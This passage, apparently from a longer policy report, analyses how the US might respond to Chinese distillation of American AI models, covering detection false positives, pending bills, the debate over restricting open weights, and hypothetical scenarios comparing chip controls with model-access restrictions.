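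Stricter detection also flags more innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 innocent customers, who would make up more than two thirds of the flagged accounts. These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem arises whenever distillers are rare. Looking for networks of accounts with shared payments or matching prompts should reduce the errors, though a university or a reseller's honest customers can look like a network too.

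The bans also affect people who have nothing to do with distillation. A Chinese-owned shop in Singapore can't buy Claude, and neither can a student in Tehran. Both can use an open-weight Chinese model instead, so American companies lose some users to their Chinese competitors.

### Bills and orders on distillation

The US government has made accusations about distillation but has so far done little to regulate it. Zhou found that, as of mid-October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it, despite the White House memorandum in April and the joint advisory in September.

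Several bills would change this to different degrees:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) is meant to keep foreign companies from copying American models. Hansen wants Congress to pass it and the government to put the implicated Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the normal sharing of open models.
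- A third bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

Voluntary standards could help smaller companies copy the leading laboratories' defenses. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain less, since they already have strong commercial reasons to stop distillers. The effect of penalties would depend on what the Chinese company needs from the United States. Suppliers already need a license to sell advanced chips to Moonshot, so an Entity List designation would add little. It would hurt a company such as Alibaba more, because Alibaba buys many other American products and has customers abroad.

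Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5–10% of the cost, then overtake it if the American AI market faltered. The lag is probably shorter now, around three or four months on most measures. The cost figure is harder to check, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

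The Remote Access Security Act covers the remote use of controlled items, but the weights of closed models have not been on the control list as such since 4E091 was deleted. BIS would probably have to restore some version of that control before it could use the new power to limit who can use Claude or GPT.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

The case for restriction is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible and gives everyone access. Moonshot can't cut off a North Korean user who runs a copy of Kimi K3 in Pyongyang, and having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Open models also have serious capabilities now. GLM 5.3, for example, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Open weights also make it easier to train another model on the original's outputs, because developers can use its full reasoning and exact output probabilities without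 creating fake accounts.

One argument against restriction is that it would also affect people who use the models for good purposes. In 2025 BIS pointed to independent safety researchers, and to small companies that had built some of the best translation software on open weights. Outsiders can inspect an open model for dangerous abilities, but with a closed model they can run only the tests its owner permits. Restriction may also face a constitutional obstacle. In 2000 a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. It's unclear whether courts would extend that protection to model weights, which no person can read.

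BIS's original reasoning has become weaker in one respect, because it relied on open models being clearly less powerful than closed ones, and the best open models are now only a few months behind. Publishing them is therefore more dangerous than it was, but an American ban would now do less to reduce the danger. If the United States had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, a Russian or Iranian developer could have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

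An American ban also couldn't recall a published model. A court could order an American website to take down Kimi K3's weights, but users and Chinese hosting sites would keep their copies, so the order would mostly inconvenience Americans. The government can bar its own agencies from using Chinese models, which protects them but doesn't affect what Sber runs.

Stopping Chinese developers from publishing is almost as hard. In 2025 the United States claimed authority over closed models trained on its chips, and it could extend that claim to open ones. But Moonshot is in Beijing and would have little reason to apply for a US license to publish its weights. Sanctions could penalize companies with business abroad for publishing. Those companies might respond by keeping their best models closed, which would hurt Russia and Iran more than China, since Chinese developers would still have their own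 weights.

Restrictions on closed models could still slow open ones indirectly. If Chinese open-weight models owe much of their quality to data distilled from American models, then better defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic would also slow improvement in the models that everyone else can download a few months later. This is probably the most useful effect such restrictions can have on open models, but its size depends on how much distillation contributes, which is still disputed.

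### Would either kind of restriction work alone?

Restrictions on models mainly affect imitation and misuse, while restrictions on compute mainly affect a country's ability to train new models itself. Two hypothetical cases show how these restrictions depend on each other.

**Only compute is blocked.** Suppose that from January 2027 no more foreign chips reach China and its companies lose every overseas lease, but they can still use and distill American models. They would have about 1.8 million H100e at home, on ChinaTalk's estimate. Suppose also that the best American model of 2027 takes 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as Nesov guesses, and that a year later a follower can match it with a third of that by copying methods and training on its outputs. The follower's run would need

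$$32{,}000 \times \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{26}} = 160{,}000$$

The follower's training run would occupy H100s equal to 9% of China's stock for 90 days. China could manage that, though probably for only a few companies at a time. If American runs kept growing fivefold a year, the follower would need 800,000 H100s in 2029 and 4 million in 2030. Even if Huawei supplied a million H100-equivalents a year, a single run would by then occupy most of the country's chips.

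Blocking compute alone would therefore let China keep following for two or three years before it fell further and further behind. The block would do very little to prevent misuse, since running one copy of Kimi K3 takes only about 35 H100s. Russia, with roughly 11,000 H100e in documented hardware, would need more than three years for the 2028 training run and would keep downloading trained models instead.

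Suppose that no one in an embargoed state can use, distill or steal an American model, and that American companies stop publishing weights, but anyone can buy Nvidia's chips. Chinese laboratories could no longer learn from American models and would probably lose ground at first. But they could run far more experiments, which is how laboratories develop their own methods. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, and a company as large as ByteDance could afford something similar. China already has the researchers, so it could plausibly catch up within a few years.

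Russia would do well in this case too. At the price Indosat paid in Jakarta, Sber could buy the 14,000 Blackwells needed for a 90-day frontier run for about $600 million. Its engineers have less experience than China's and might waste the first attempt. Meanwhile, they could keep using Qwen and DeepSeek, because a block on American models doesn't cover Chinese ones.

Against a country with China's talent and money, compute controls matter more than restrictions on model access, and leaks undermine them less. If smugglers get a tenth of the chips through, the buyer has a tenth of the computing power, but one stolen or published copy of a model gives away the whole model. A closed model's advantage also lasts only months, while a chip stays useful for years.

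Model restrictions still make compute controls more effective, because chip controls on their own encourage distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked Washington for tighter export controls in response to distillation (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*; 新智元). The request serves their commercial interests but also suggests that neither expects its account bans to be enough.

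Restricting both chips and trained models should work best on a state that has few chips and no good models of its own, such as Russia or Iran. But those states get their models from China, and the United States can influence that supply only by slowing China down.
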